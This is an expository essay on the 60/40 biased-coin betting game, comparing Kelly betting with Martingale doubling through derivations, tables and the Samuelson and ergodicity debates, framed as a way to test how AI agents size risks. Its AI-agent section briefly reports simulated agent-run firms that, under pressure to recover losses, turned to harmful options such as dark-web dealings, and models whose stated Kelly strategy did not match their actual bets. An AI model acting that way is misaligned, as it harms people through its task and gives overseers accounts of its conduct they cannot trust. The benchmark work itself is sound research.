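# The biased-coin betting game as a test of how AI agents size risks

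## The game, the two betting rules and the question about AI agents

In the biased-coin betting game, a player decides how much money to risk on a favourable bet. The player receives a small sum, learns that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and may then bet any part of the money on each of a long series of flips. Heads is clearly the right bet, so the difficulty is in choosing how much to stake. Two rules for choosing the stake have long histories. The Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly set out in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), is to bet a constant share of the remaining money. The Martingale rule, which European gamblers were already using in the eighteenth century, is to double the bet after every loss. The game can also be used to test AI systems that have money or other resources to spend, since their bets show how they handle the risk of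 losing everything.

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, ran the game with 61 people, mostly economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. Each player started with $25 and read, in bold type, that the simulated coin had a 60% chance of heads. For thirty minutes, players could bet any amount from one cent to their full balance on heads or tails. Bets paid even money, so a $5 bet either won or lost $5. The coin took about four seconds to land, which limited the game to about 300 flips. At the end, players received their balance, up to a maximum of $250. They learned of this maximum only when their next bet could reach it.

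The bankroll is the money a player has left to bet with, and the stake is the amount put on one bet. The betting fraction is the stake divided by the bankroll, so a $5 stake from a $25 bankroll is a betting fraction of 20%. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For $5 on heads, that is 0.6 × $5 − 0.4 × $5 = $1. The edge is the expected profit per dollar staked, which is 0.2 on heads and −0.2 on tails. Varying the stakes cannot make the expected profit on tails positive.

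Ruin means losing the whole bankroll, or so much of it that play cannot usefully go on. The definition includes near-total loss because a player who always stakes a fraction of the bankroll never reaches zero. Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with less than $2 as bust.

A player with a positive edge can still go broke. Suppose someone starts with $25 and bets everything on heads on every flip. Each time, betting everything has a higher expected profit than any smaller stake, starting with $5 on the first flip. After ten flips the expected bankroll is $25 × 1.2<sup>10</sup>, about $155. But the player has a 0.6<sup>10</sup> chance, about 0.6%, of getting ten heads in a row and finishing with $25,600, and otherwise finishes with nothing. Kelly made the general point that staking everything maximises a gambler's expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing it goes broke with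 probability one.

### Both rules over the same three flips

Under the Kelly criterion, a player bets the fraction of the bankroll that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, that fraction is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of winning. For this coin, the fraction is 20%. Under the Martingale rule, a player doubles the stake after each loss and returns to the first stake after a win. The rule doesn't set the first stake, so this example uses $1. A Kelly player and a Martingale player each start with $25 and bet on heads, and the coin lands tails, tails, heads.

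| Flip | Result | Kelly stake | Kelly bankroll after | Martingale stake | Martingale bankroll after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | $5.00 | $20.00 | $1.00 | $24.00 |
| 2 | Tails | $4.00 | $16.00 | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| 3 | Heads | $3.20 | $19.20 | $4.00 | $26.00 |

The doubling player finishes $1 ahead, because the $4 win more than covers the losses of $1 and $2, while the Kelly player finishes $5.80 down. Short records often make doubling look better than it is, because a win usually arrives before the money runs out. Three heads in a row would have left the Kelly player with $43.20 and the doubling player with only $28.

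Three tails would have left the Kelly player with $12.80 and a next stake of $2.56. The doubling player would have had more left, $18, but would have had to stake $8 of it, or 44%, on the next flip. One more loss would have left $10, too little to cover the required stake of $16, so the player could no longer follow the rule. The probability of four tails in any given four flips is only 2.56%, but such a run is almost certain to occur at least once in 300 flips.

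Scientific American's *The Gambling Strategy That’s Guaranteed to Make Money* traces the appeal of doubling to the fact that a player with unlimited money and time would eventually win, for a profit equal to the first stake. But the stakes grow exponentially and the bankroll is finite. On the 60/40 coin, every bet on heads has a positive edge, so a doubling player who goes broke does so only because of the size of the stakes, as does a player who goes all-in.

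The two rules also use different information. A Kelly player needs to know only the current bankroll, and the order of the flips doesn't affect the final bankroll. For example, one head and two tails leave that player with $25 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = $19.20. For the doubling player, the order matters. If the head had come first, the two tails after it would have left $23, and the next stake would have been $4. Haghani and Dewey observe that, because the flips are independent, a sound strategy depends on the account balance and ignores the pattern of earlier flips. A doubling player sets the stake by the number of losses since the last win, which has no bearing on the next flip.

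### The other meaning of "martingale"

In probability theory, "martingale" instead means a random process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. It is a model of a fair game. *The Origins of the Word “Martingale”* (Mansuy, 2009) traces how the process and the betting rule came to share a name. From 1750 on, the abbé Prévost's dictionary defined the gamblers' rule, for the card game faro, as doubling the stake at each loss so as to leave with a sure profit after a single win. Casanova wrote in his memoirs that he won with it three or four times a day through the rest of a Venetian carnival. In another passage, which Scientific American quotes, he kept to the same method and lost everything. The mathematician Jean Ville borrowed the word from gamblers for his doctoral thesis. Joseph Doob, who reviewed the thesis, used the word in his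 own book and so brought it into English.

Each bet on heads with the 60/40 coin raises the player's expected bankroll, so the bankroll is not a martingale in the mathematical sense, even when the player follows the Martingale rule. With a fair coin, the bankroll would be a martingale under doubling or any other way of setting stakes from a finite bankroll. From here on, "Martingale rule" refers only to the doubling of stakes.

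### Other ways to play

Haghani and Dewey saw a good many players who followed neither rule. Some made small, constant bets, apparently to reduce the probability of ruin. The web page *The Kelly Criterion* calculates that betting $1 a flip from a bankroll of $100, for 300 flips, has an expected gain of $60, and that going broke would take 100 more tails than heads. Starting with $25, the expected gain is nearly the same, and the chance of ever going broke at $1 a flip is (2/3)<sup>25</sup>, or about one in 25,000. Flat stakes of that size are very safe, but they stay at $1 even when the bankroll has grown to $50 or $80, so the winnings never compound.

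Other players bet their whole bankroll on a single flip, which carries a 40% chance of ruin if they bet on heads and 60% if they bet on tails. Others bet too little and then too much, so their average stake was moderate even though some of their bets were very large. Many bet on tails, several of them after a string of heads. Given these bets, it is less surprising that 28% of the group went bust on a coin that favoured them.

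Doubling after a loss is the strictest form of loss chasing, in which a player bets more, or keeps betting, because of an earlier loss. The players who told Haghani and Dewey that something like a Martingale was the best strategy meant raising their bets after losses, not necessarily doubling them. The Kelly criterion also has a looser form, fractional Kelly, in which a player stakes only part of the Kelly fraction. A player who always stakes 10% of the bankroll is betting half the Kelly fraction, and gives up some growth for smaller swings.

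A player can also sit out all 300 flips and keep the $25 with no chance of ruin, so a low rate of ruin is not by itself a sign of good judgement. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had AI models bet on football through a simulated season of the English Premier League. It required at least one bet on every matchday so that the models would work on their forecasts instead of abstaining, although a bet of a penny was enough.

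### Why the question arises for AI agents

Language models are the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language-model agent is one that takes a series of actions, often with software tools, to carry out a task. Such agents have begun to handle money. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT wallet that agents can use to pay for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check on every purchase and an initial release limited to some paying subscribers in the United States. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), users may eventually let agents buy on their own within set spending limits, categories or periods of time. A spending limit caps the total loss, but the agent would still decide how much of the allowance to commit at once and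 what to do after a bad purchase.

Computing is also a budget, since each step of an agent's work costs money to run. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reported on internal Amazon figures for AI projects that had gone far over budget. One of them, a $1.8 million job on Anthropic's model Claude, overshot by 860% and failed. The overrun need not have come from anything like a gambler's error, but it shows that spending on computing can use up a budget, or far exceed it, before the work is done.

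In other cases the agent runs a whole business. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small agent-run companies, many of which went bankrupt. They found that the pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose and how often it used them. Some of the options for recovering losses were harmful, including dark-web dealings. Like the second flip in the table above, these choices bear on what a player does after losing money, though they concern tools rather than bet sizes.

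Tests in which agents manage money already exist, but their results are hard to read as evidence about risk. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance, which combines everything the model did well or badly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses in the real world and compete for profit. Faisal (2026) reports the first results in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and all fifteen lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. That could equally have been prudence or a failure to try, and we can't tell which from the ranking because nobody knows what another dollar of advertising would have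 earned.

The football betting in KellyBench is closer to the coin game, because the agent places explicit stakes from a bankroll. Every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. But the models also had to estimate the probabilities themselves, and the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%. A model whose forecasts were no better than the market's would have lost money on average however carefully it sized its bets.

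The coin removes this uncertainty. The player knows the probability and the payoff, and the flips are independent, so a poor result is due to bad stakes or bad luck, and with enough flips an observer can tell which. Caution also has a known cost, since each dollar the player holds back gives up 20 cents of expected profit on that flip. An agent that stakes 10% of its bankroll and an agent that refuses to play are both avoiding ruin, and an observer can calculate how much expected profit each gives up to do so.

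Asking a model once how much it would bet reveals very little about its betting rule, although it is quicker than having the model play the game. A $5 bet on heads from $25 is the Kelly stake, but it is also the first bet of a player who always stakes $5 and of one who starts at $5 and doubles after each loss. Their stakes differ only after a loss, when the Kelly player bets $4, the flat player $5 and the doubling player $10. After a second loss, the Kelly player bets $3.20 and the flat player $5 again, while the doubling player needs $20 but has only $10 left.

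The trait of interest is ruin-avoidance, a consistent tendency to choose stakes that keep the chance of ruin low even when larger stakes have a higher expected payoff. Consistency can be observed only over many bets, especially bets that follow losses. A model's account of its own strategy can't replace the record of its bets, because some models in KellyBench discussed the Kelly criterion and then sized their bets in some other way.

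## What the Kelly criterion predicts for a 60/40 coin

A player who stakes a fixed fraction *f* of the bankroll on heads multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f* with every head and by 1 − *f* with every tail. After *H* heads and *T* tails, in any order, a starting bankroll *B*<sub>0</sub> has become *B*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *f*)<sup>*H*</sup>(1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. Dividing the sum by the number of flips, *n*, gives the average growth per flip:

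(*H*/*n*) ln(1 + *f*) + (*T*/*n*) ln(1 − *f*)

By the law of large numbers, the share of heads approaches the coin's probability of heads, *p*, as the flips go on. The average growth per flip therefore approaches the log growth rate:

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

If *g* is 0.02, the bankroll grows by about 2% a flip in the long run. If *g* is negative, the bankroll shrinks towards zero.

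The slope of *g* is zero at the best fraction, which means *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives the Kelly fraction, 2*p* − 1. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is its only peak.

Kelly derived the formula while studying a communication problem. A gambler receives baseball results over a private wire while bets are still open, but the wire sometimes garbles them. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler faces the same odds as someone betting on the 60/40 coin. Kelly showed that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. For this coin, that rate is 0.029 bits per flip, or 0.0201 in the natural logarithms used here.

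*Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) gives the Kelly fraction as *f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* for a bet that wins with probability *p* and pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked. This equals the edge divided by the odds. *The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a loaded die that shows six 20% of the time and pays 5 to 1. The edge is 0.2, as with the coin, but the Kelly fraction is only 4% because the player loses four times out of five. If the fraction is negative, the player should not bet. For tails on the 60/40 coin, it is −20%.

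### Growth at different stakes

The table applies the formula to the 60/40 coin. It also gives the median and mean bankroll after 300 flips from $25, assuming no maximum payout and money that can be divided into fractions of a cent.

| Betting fraction | Log growth rate per flip | Median final bankroll | Mean final bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
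| 30% | 0.0147 | $2,087 | $977 million |
| 40% | −0.0024 | $12 | $266 billion |
| 50% | −0.0340 | Less than a cent | $65 trillion |
| 100% | Minus infinity | $0 | $1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Staking 40% yields no growth even though every bet has a positive edge, because a win and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel. At 40%, one head and one tail leave 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of the bankroll, and at a stake of *f* they leave 1 − *f*<sup>2</sup>. Swings therefore reduce growth by about *f*<sup>2</sup>/2 per flip, while the edge adds 0.2*f*. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) uses this approximation for any even-money bet with a small edge. The gain is proportional to the stake and the reduction to its square, so they are equal at twice the Kelly fraction, where both are 0.08 for this coin.

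The exact break-even fraction for this coin is slightly lower (38.9%) because the approximation leaves out some smaller terms. Over five flips with the expected three heads and two tails, $100 becomes $110.59 with 20% bets, $98.78 with 40% bets and $84.38 with 50% bets.

Miller (2025), in *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games*, also derives this threshold and describes the bankroll for stakes above it as a supermartingale, a process whose expected value never rises. This is true of the logarithm of the bankroll but not of the bankroll itself, whose expected value keeps rising with the stake up to 100%, as the last column of the table shows.

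### Why the mean and the median differ

Betting 20% of the bankroll on heads multiplies the expected bankroll by 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 per flip. After 300 flips, the mean is $25 × 1.04<sup>300</sup>, about $3.2 million. The median player gets 180 heads and 120 tails and ends with $25 × 1.2<sup>180</sup> × 0.8<sup>120</sup>, or $10,504.

The mean is about 300 times the median because each head that replaces a tail multiplies the final bankroll by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. Ten more heads than expected would raise the final bankroll from $10,504 to about $606,000, while ten fewer would reduce it to $182. The lucky player gains far more dollars than the unlucky one loses, which pulls the mean up. About two-thirds of players would finish between $410 and $269,000. Only about 4% would finish above the mean, and about 4% would finish with less than their starting $25.

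At higher stakes the mean depends on even rarer games. For a player who bets everything on every flip, all of the mean comes from the single sequence of 300 heads.

Betting 20% of the bankroll on every flip gives a higher median result over 300 flips than any other fixed fraction. A more cautious player might instead maximise the tenth percentile, the result that nine players in ten would match or beat. The tenth percentile is 169 heads, for which the best fraction is about 12.7%. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (2026) proves that the best stake for any such percentile approaches the Kelly fraction as the game gets longer. With 3,000 flips, the tenth-percentile player would stake about 17.7%.

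### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly compared two gamblers who bet on the same endless series of flips, each staking a different fixed fraction of their money. With probability one, the gambler who uses the Kelly fraction will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of the other. This requires that gamblers can reinvest their winnings and vary the size of their bets. In Kelly's counterexample, a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but forbids him to bet his winnings. His profits add up but don't compound, so he should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected profit.

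Kelly's proof didn't cover players who change their betting fraction according to earlier results. The statistician Leo Breiman extended it to them in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), which assumes independent repetitions of one favourable game and infinitely divisible money. He allowed the competing strategy to depend on the whole history of play, so his results also apply to players who double their bets after losses.

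Breiman judged strategies by how much money the player has after many bets and by how long the player takes to reach a distant target. He showed that no strategy ends up infinitely far ahead of Kelly betting, and that a strategy that never risks the whole bankroll must either come to resemble Kelly betting or fall infinitely far behind it. He also showed that as the target grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it. For any target, Kelly betting takes at most a fixed number of bets longer, on average, than the fastest strategy. The proof about time excludes only certain irrational probabilities of heads, so it holds for 0.6.

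These results concern the long run, which *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* warns "can be quite long" when bets are risky. If one player stakes 20% and another 10% on the same flips of the 60/40 coin, the 20% player has about an 81% chance of being ahead after 300 flips. That chance reaches 95% only after about 1,050 flips. Breiman found that other strategies have a better chance of reaching a fixed target in a fixed number of flips, so a deadline or a cap on winnings can change the best stake.

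### Drawdowns and fractional Kelly

A drawdown is a fall in the bankroll from a peak to a later low. A Kelly player loses 49% of the bankroll after three tails in a row, which happens about once every 24 flips, according to *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on an online forum. A 300-flip game would therefore have about a dozen such runs.

A player who stakes 20% of the bankroll on every flip has a 40% to 50% chance of ever falling to half the starting bankroll or below. The chance is at most 50% because the expected value of one divided by the bankroll stays the same from flip to flip (0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1). It can be as low as 40% because the bankroll moves in jumps and can overshoot the halfway mark. For a player who stakes 10%, a similar calculation gives a chance of 9% to 12%. This player keeps about three-quarters of the 20% stake's log growth rate and loses only 27% of the bankroll to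 three tails in a row.

Drawdowns can be worse when the edge is larger, because the Kelly fraction is larger too. In *On Kelly Betting*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) considered a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 98%. A single tail loses 98% of the bankroll, and the probability of at least one tail in 252 flips is 92%. To limit such losses, they suggest capping the expected drawdown when choosing the fraction.

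Practitioners also bet less than the Kelly fraction because they may have misjudged the edge. Suppose a player believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. The Kelly fraction is then 10%, so a player who stakes 20% is betting double Kelly, and the bankroll doesn't grow. A player aiming for half Kelly would stake 10%, which is the right amount. An error in the other direction does less harm. If the true figure is 65%, the 20% stake is too small, but the bankroll still grows at 0.040 per flip, compared with a maximum of 0.046.

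Noisy estimates of the coin's bias reduce growth even when they are right on average. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* gives a formula for the expected growth of a player who bets the Kelly fraction based on a noisy estimate. If the estimates for this coin have a standard error of five percentage points, the formula gives a log growth rate of about 0.015, compared with 0.020 for a player who knows the true probability.

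The mathematician Edward Thorp used the Kelly criterion in casino blackjack, where a card counter's edge changes from hand to hand. According to Dubach's *Bet Sizing at the Frontier*, most people who use the criterion today bet half or a quarter of the Kelly fraction. In the coin game, the player is told the probability of heads, so the only reason to bet less than the Kelly fraction is to reduce swings in the bankroll, unless the player distrusts the instructions.

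### Samuelson's objection

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but denied that it determines how people should bet. He granted that a bettor who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will, "with odds that go to one", beat a bettor who follows his own tastes for risk. But he didn't think this gave the second bettor a reason to change his tastes. Other prominent economists disagreed. Harry Markowitz had argued for Kelly's strategy as early as 1959, according to *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012).

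Samuelson's argument rests on expected utility theory, in which a person attaches a value, or utility, to each level of wealth and chooses the action with the highest average utility. The Kelly fraction is the best choice for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Dubach illustrates this with a bet that has equal chances of doubling or halving everything a person owns. Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent to the bet, but Dubach thinks most people would refuse it.

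In a common family of utility functions, *w*<sup>1−*η*</sup>/(1 − *η*), a higher *η* means more risk aversion, and *η* = 1 stands for logarithmic utility. With the 60/40 coin, the best fraction to bet, *f*, satisfies (1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*) = 1.5<sup>1/*η*</sup>.

| Risk aversion (*η*) | Best fraction on the 60/40 coin | Probability of heads at which this is the Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (values every dollar equally) | 100% | 100% |
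| 0.5 (square root of wealth) | 38.5% | 69% |
| 1 (logarithm of wealth) | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 55% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 53% |

The formula does not include the number of flips, so a player with *η* = 2 should stake 10.1% whether one flip remains or a million. This is Samuelson's point about long games. Half Kelly is almost exactly right for this player, and the player's risk aversion is enough to justify it.

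The two sides disagree about cases like the square-root player, who stakes 38.5% of the bankroll on each flip. After 300 flips, this player's median bankroll is only $34, and the player finishes ahead of a Kelly player on the same flips in about 4% of games. The average square root of the final bankroll is still about four times as high as with Kelly stakes, because the gains in the few games in which this player finishes ahead are large enough to outweigh the other 96%.

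Supporters of Kelly betting see this as a reason to reject the calculation. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* (1999) objects that Samuelson's counterexamples depend on events whose probability vanishes over time. People who follow such a utility function will almost surely end up with less utility, by their own measure, than if they had maximised growth. The paper also concedes that the time available in economic problems is often short.

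### The argument from ergodicity

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators defend maximizing growth without appealing to utility. They call their approach ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many players at one moment equals its average for one player over a long time. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) explains a coin flip from Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann in which heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails removes 40%. With a fair coin, expected wealth rises by 5% a flip. But one head and one tail leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting amount, so a player who keeps going almost certainly loses nearly everything. Similarly, if a player stakes 40% of the bankroll on each flip of the 60/40 coin, the mean bankroll grows by 8% a flip while the typical bankroll shrinks by 0.2%.

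Each player sees only one sequence of flips, so Peters and his collaborators argue that a player should maximise growth over time and ignore the average over hypothetical players. The logarithm then arises because the bets compound. Kelly similarly wrote that his reason for using the logarithm was unrelated to the value the gambler placed on money. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) adds that expected utility theory gives no reason for choosing one utility function over another. Growth maximisation bases the choice on how bets change wealth, using the logarithm when they compound and money itself when they add fixed sums, as they do for Kelly's gambler who has one dollar a week to bet.

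*Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a forum post that draws on Peters, describes two gamblers with $100 each. Alice can buy 100 one-dollar tickets, each with an independent 60% chance of doubling her dollar. She can expect to finish the round with about $120, because her wins and losses average out. Bob can buy only one ticket per round, at any price he likes. If he spends all his money each time, the average is almost useless for predicting his own result.

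Economists can accept all of this and still ask why Bob should prefer a good typical result to a small chance of a huge one. One reader of the post replied that someone who valued every dollar equally would bet everything each round, lose it, and have no regrets. That may seem absurd because hardly anyone values money that way, which is itself a claim about utility.

In a blog post on ergodicity economics, Collins points out that a growth maximiser and a person with logarithmic utility make the same choices when bets compound, so those choices can't show which theory is right. The theories make different predictions about bets that add or subtract fixed sums. A growth maximiser who doesn't fear ruin should accept any such bet with a positive expected profit, but people often refuse them.

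Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) gave a more recent reply in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (this Samuelson is Larry, not Paul). They used the mathematics of rare events to study what people with different utility functions should do over very long periods. The law of large numbers makes the share of heads predictable, but wealth depends so strongly on small deviations in that share that unlikely sequences can still determine the best action. They found that someone with *η* below 1 should bet as a Kelly player would with a more favourable coin, and someone with *η* above 1 as if the coin were less favourable. The last column of the table above gives those coins. Only someone with logarithmic utility should bet as a Kelly player would with the real coin. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to give rare events so much weight.

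The economists have the better argument about whether everyone ought to use the Kelly criterion. Growth over time describes what will almost certainly happen to a player, but wanting to maximize it is still a preference. Peters's argument is more useful as a warning that the mean is a very poor forecast for any one player who bets large fractions of their money. Both sides accept that Kelly betting almost surely wins in the long run, that overbetting lowers growth and adds risk, and that endless all-in betting almost surely ends in ruin.

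### What counts as an error

Betting on tails is an error under either theory because it offers the same payoffs as heads with a smaller chance of winning. Refusing every bet is also hard to defend, since a small enough stake on heads is better than no stake for anyone whose utility rises smoothly with wealth. A player with a special dislike of losses might still refuse.

Sizing bets by the order of past flips is also an error. The flips are independent, so no level of risk aversion justifies betting more just because the last flip was tails.

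The size of the stake is more a matter of taste. Staking 10% fits a moderate aversion to risk. Staking 30% is an error for someone who wants growth and small drawdowns, because 10% gives slightly more growth with much smaller swings. Someone who values very large, unlikely wins enough could choose 30%, or even 50%, without contradiction. But they could not also claim to be maximising long-run growth, since a constant 50% stake makes the typical bankroll shrink by more than 3% a flip.

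Collins notes that people in betting experiments also have savings outside the experiment, which should make them less cautious within it. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has $1,000 elsewhere and can bet on only one flip. The best stake would be 20% of $1,025, or $205, which is more than the $25 available, so this person should bet all $25. With 300 flips to come, the person should hold something back, because going broke would mean missing the later bets, but the best stake would no longer be 20% of the bankroll.

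Whether a 40% stake is a mistake therefore depends on the goal. If a person or a language model is told to maximise the typical final bankroll over many flips, with no cap on winnings, the right fraction is 20%, and the growth table shows how much more slowly the bankroll grows at any other fraction.

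## What doubling after losses does to a bankroll

Under the Martingale rule, the fraction of the bankroll a player bets rises with each loss. With $25 and a first stake of $1, the first bet is a very cautious 4% of the bankroll. After one loss the player stakes 8% of what remains, after two losses 18%, and after three losses 44%. That fourth bet is heavy overbetting, since it exceeds the break-even fraction of 38.9%.

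The rule is appealing because one win recovers all the losses before it. A cycle is a series of bets that begins with the first stake and ends with a win. If the player loses *n* bets in a row, the losses add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 first stakes. The next bet is 2<sup>*n*</sup> first stakes, so a win leaves a profit of one first stake, however long the losing run was. On the 60/40 coin, 60% of cycles end on the first flip and 97.4% end within four, so the player's record is mostly a string of $1 gains.

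Doubling after losses usually makes a profit over a short run, even in roulette, where the odds favour the house. Pflaumer, in *A Statistical Analysis of the Roulette Martingale System*, calculated that someone who stops after 20 rounds has a nearly 98% chance of being ahead. *The martingale index* points out that bettors who keep doubling and win can forget the doubts and anxiety they felt along the way.

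*Understanding gambling behaviour and risk attitudes using cryptocurrency-based casino blockchain data* (Meng and Fu, 2020) describes a gambler who doubled the stake after losses in an online dice game. The gambler started with 0.2 Ether, a cryptocurrency, and returned to that stake after every win. Profits rose in almost a straight line until six losses in a row caused a sharp drop. During that run the gambler stopped doubling at 1.6 Ether and repeated that stake, perhaps because 3.2 was too much to risk. After 172 bets over two days, the gambler was still 4.34 Ether ahead.

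The cost of a losing run grows much faster than its length. Ten losses in a row cost 1,023 times the first stake, and the next bet requires another 1,024 times that stake. A smaller first stake helps only a little, because halving it lets the same bankroll cover roughly one more loss.

### From $25 over 300 flips

With $25 and a $1 first stake, four tails in a row stop the player, because the remaining $10 can't cover a $16 bet. Each head completes a cycle and leaves the player $1 ahead of where the cycle began. Rabung and Hyland's *Analysis of a Betting System* gives the chance of completing *m* cycles as (1 − *q*<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>, where *q* is the probability of losing a bet and *k* is the number of losses in a row that stops the player. The formula assumes that the winnings never become large enough to cover a longer run of losses. Over 300 flips, the coin lands heads 180 times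 on average, and the winnings do become large enough, so the calculation needs several stages.

| Bankroll at start of cycle | Losses in a row that stop the player | Chance per cycle | Cycles at this level | Chance of completing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25–$30 | 4 | 2.56% | 6 | 85.6% |
| $31–$62 | 5 | 1.02% | 32 | 71.9% |
| $63–$126 | 6 | 0.41% | 64 | 76.9% |
| $127–$204 | 7 | 0.16% | 78 | 88.0% |

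The product of the last column is the player's chance of never meeting a run of tails that the bankroll can't cover, about 42%. Four tails in a row can stop the player only during the first six cycles. Most of the risk comes early, with about 38% of players unable to continue by the end of the first 38 cycles (roughly 63 flips). A player who set aside all winnings and always bet from $25 could be stopped by four tails in any cycle, and would have less than a 1% chance of completing 180 cycles.

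The 42% of players who succeed by doubling after losses finish with about $205, which is their original $25 plus $1 for each of about 180 heads. The median Kelly player also gets 180 heads but finishes with $10,504. A Kelly player finishes above $205 in about 87% of games.

The other 58% may have some money left. A player stopped by four tails at $25 still has $10, and one who gets further may have between $0 and $77. If they all quit once stopped, they would keep about $20 on average. Across all players, including the successful ones, the median final bankroll would be about $37 and the mean about $97.

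Players who have been doubling to recover losses may not want to quit, though. If these players bet everything they had left on the next flip, about 24% of everyone who started the game would then be broke. Going back to a $1 stake is less drastic, but a player with $10 needs 15 completed cycles to recover the lost $15, and three tails in a row would now stop the player again.

With a ten-cent first stake, the chance of getting through 180 cycles of doubling rises to about 88%, but a player who succeeds finishes with only $43.

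### Why doubling cannot change the edge

Scientific American gives an example with a fair coin. A player with $7 wants to reach $8 and can afford bets of $1, $2 and $4. Seven times out of eight the player gains $1, and one time out of eight the player loses all $7. The gains and losses average out to zero.

Pflaumer's *Simple Martingale Betting versus Labouchere Betting at Roulette* gives the general formula. If the player can afford at most *n* bets in a cycle and loses each bet with probability *q*, the expected profit is 1 − (2*q*)<sup>*n*</sup> times the first stake. This is negative if *q* is above one half and positive if it is below. The table applies the formula to a player who starts at $1 and can afford four bets.

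| Game | Chance of losing all four bets | $1 gains for each $15 loss | Expected profit per cycle | Expected profit per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-money bet in European roulette | 6.95% | 13.4 | −$0.11 | −$0.027 |
| Fair coin | 6.25% | 15 | $0 | $0 |
| Heads on the 60/40 coin | 2.56% | 38.1 | $0.59 | $0.20 |

The last column is the edge on a single bet. Every dollar staked on heads has an expected profit of 20 cents, whether the player stakes it after a win or after three losses. In roulette every dollar staked has an expected loss, and no arrangement of bets can remove it. *Rational roulette* quotes Wilson's description of system makers who take losing plays and "somehow add them together to get an expected win".

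The same holds over a long series of bets. Ethier and Stefanello (2025), in *Long-term behavior of casino games*, proved that total profit divided by the total amount staked approaches the edge, even if the player bases each stake on earlier results. The proof requires that the average stake doesn't shrink to zero and that very large stakes are not too common. A casino's betting limit ensures the second condition. In one of their examples, a player doubles after losses but returns to the first stake whenever the next doubling would exceed the limit. This player's losses per dollar staked still approach the house's advantage.

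The result does not hold if stakes have no limit and the player has unlimited money. A player who doubles after losses is then ahead after every win, even in a game that favours the house. But the expected amount staked in each cycle is infinite if the coin is fair or unfavourable. On the 60/40 coin, the player stakes an average of $5 per cycle to win $1, which is again 20 cents per dollar staked.

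Kuszmaul (2026), in *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, explains that gamblers who make fair bets and can't borrow have at most a 1 in *r* chance of multiplying their bankroll by *r* before going broke, whatever system they use. Turning $25 into $205 therefore has at most a 12% chance of success. A player who starts with a $1 bet and doubles it after each loss has about a 5% chance of completing the 180 cycles needed on a fair coin. The bias of the 60/40 coin raises that chance to 42%.

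Borrowing can make a risky strategy look good for longer. In Kuszmaul's model, a company that can risk ten times its own money on each bet has about a 50% chance of multiplying that money a thousandfold, even though every bet is fair. It makes many bets that are each likely to win a little but have a small chance of leaving it deep in debt. A doubling cycle produces similar results, so a long run of steady profits is weak evidence of an edge in either case.

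### How doubling wastes a favourable coin

Each of the doubling player's bets on the 60/40 coin has a positive expected profit, but the bets are badly sized. A player who starts at $1 and quits when a losing run leaves too little to double the bet again has an expected profit of about $72 over 300 flips. Betting a flat $1 has an expected profit of $60 and almost no chance of ruin. Betting a flat $2 has a higher expected profit than doubling, nearly $120, and a lower chance of ruin. The chance of ever having too little left for another $2 bet is (2/3)<sup>12</sup>, or less than 1%.

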